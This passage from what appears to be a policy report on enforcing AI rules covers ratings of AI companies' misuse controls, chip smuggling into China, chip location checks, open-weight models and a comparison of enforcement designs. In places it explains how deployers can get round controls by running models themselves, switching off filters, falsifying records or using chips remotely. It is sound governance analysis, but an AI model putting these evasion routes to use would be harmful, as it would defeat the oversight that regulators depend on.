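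That doesn't mean that the controls are ready to enforce a law. For example, the companies' account checks don't amount to the full identity checks that banks carry out. Ansari therefore also rated each control against different kinds of opponent. The numbers of controls rated adequate against people who use a model and against companies that run one as a service were:

| Opponent's resources | Against a user | Against a deployer |
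|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Medium | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| High, such as a state | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The controls work less well against deployers because a deployer with enough money can run the model on its own computers, switch off filters and falsify records. The controls that worked best against deployers use cryptography, for instance to sign a record of an agent's actions so that nobody can secretly change it.

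The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked how ready seven of the controls were and agreed exactly on five. The ratings generally assume that a regulator can insist on the most protective company's version of each control, but an offender would choose the company with the least protective version. A rule that only required "output filtering" would leave offenders that choice, because the four companies' filters work very differently.

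These controls matter to countries without frontier developers because the use of AI is often the only stage they can influence. But a government that can demand a record of every question people ask a chatbot could use those records to find dissidents. Ansari compares monitoring at this stage to surveillance of communications. A law could reduce the risk by requiring companies to keep records of an agent's payments but not of private conversations.

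### Smuggled chips

A government can also restrict the advanced chips that companies need to train large models and serve them to many customers. Since 2022 the United States has banned the export of many of these chips to China. The controls are easier to enforce before the chips are sold than afterwards, because very few companies design the best chips, and the largest, Nvidia, is American. Once the chips are abroad, enforcement depends on customs officers, resellers and data centres in other countries.

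At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted that smugglers were getting computers with the company's chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) says this was the first time he had acknowledged it. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he said Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and the computers were diverted several sales down the chain.

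Huang also described Nvidia's attempt to check shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. Computers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before a data centre installs them. Megaspeed blocked some of the inspections, and Nvidia then stopped selling to it. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips. The Justice Department is still investigating.

Nvidia could cut off Megaspeed without waiting for a court, which is the main advantage of using a gatekeeper. But Megaspeed had been buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips. A seller that could lose that much business has a strong reason not to examine its customer too closely, so a government shouldn't rely on the seller alone.

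Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled into China. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips there in 2024. The controls may still have slowed Chinese companies, since smuggled chips cost more and come without the manufacturer's support. But the testimony shows that a large and wealthy state can't fully enforce even a rule about physical goods.

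Location checks could reduce the need for inspectors to track down exported chips. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An answer that fast to a server in Singapore would show that the chip wasn't in China. The Chip Security Act is before Congress, and its original 2025 version would have required location checks on exported chips.

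A chip still in its box can't respond to a location check, so officials would have to set a deadline for the buyer to install it and investigate if no response came. Location checks also don't reveal who is using a chip. Senator Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips would all pass a check that they were outside China. To stop remote use, data centres would have to identify their customers, and someone would have to verify that they did.

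*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that American lawmakers are also worried about intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Smugglers have an incentive to choose countries where customs officers take bribes and company registers don't reveal the real owners. Chip controls can therefore fail because of weak enforcement in a country that has no AI industry.

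### Why open-weight models escape

Most controls that AI companies offer work only on requests sent to their servers, so they don't affect someone who runs an open-weight model at home. Refusals and licence terms do little to stop that person, as is also the case with copied models.

Chip controls don't solve the problem either. The largest open-weight models need several expensive chips, but smaller ones run on an ordinary laptop, and developers keep making small models more capable. Anyone who already has a suitable computer can keep using it for years, regardless of export controls.

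Gatekeepers that don't depend on the model remain useful. A lender with an open-weight agent still needs banks to collect repayments and probably an app store to find customers. A fraudster still needs a way to receive victims' money. But someone who wants instructions for a nerve agent needs neither a bank nor an app store, so the remaining gatekeepers are the companies that sell ingredients and laboratory equipment.

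### Costs, abuse and victims

The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Cost | What it covers | How people can abuse it | What victims get | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic monitoring with deposits | Monitors, and money the company can't use | Harm that a machine can count | Officials extort money or overlook breaches | Refunds, if the law provides them | Legal authority to hold the money, and power to suspend companies that don't pay in |
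| Public ratings | Low | Companies that fear for their reputation | Officials sell good ratings | A warning, but no money | Honest data, and a public with other choices or political influence |
| Reputation among traders | Very low for the government | Companies that want to keep trading with each other | Members shut out competitors | Nothing, unless they belong to the network | A trusted person to keep the records |
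| Gatekeepers and technical limits | Low for payment limits, high for chip controls | Offenders who need a bank, app store, cloud service or advanced chips | Censorship and surveillance | Less harm, but seldom compensation | A gatekeeper that is willing to act or that the government can compel |

Surat's monitors cost about $5,000 per plant each year, a modest amount for factories that spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on electricity. Monitoring a lender's withdrawals could cost less because banks already record them. Other AI systems would need new records, and someone would have to check that they were complete.

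Only deposits set aside money that could go to victims, and even deposits don't guarantee that victims will receive it. People in Surat got cleaner air, but the market's rules didn't provide compensation for the soot they had already breathed. Hindustan Times reports that India's central pollution regulator gave no details of how it had spent about 484 million rupees (roughly $5 million) in environmental compensation. An AI law could avoid this by having the central bank send refunds straight to the accounts that the agent emptied. Bank records show whom to pay and how much, so the customers wouldn't have to file a claim.
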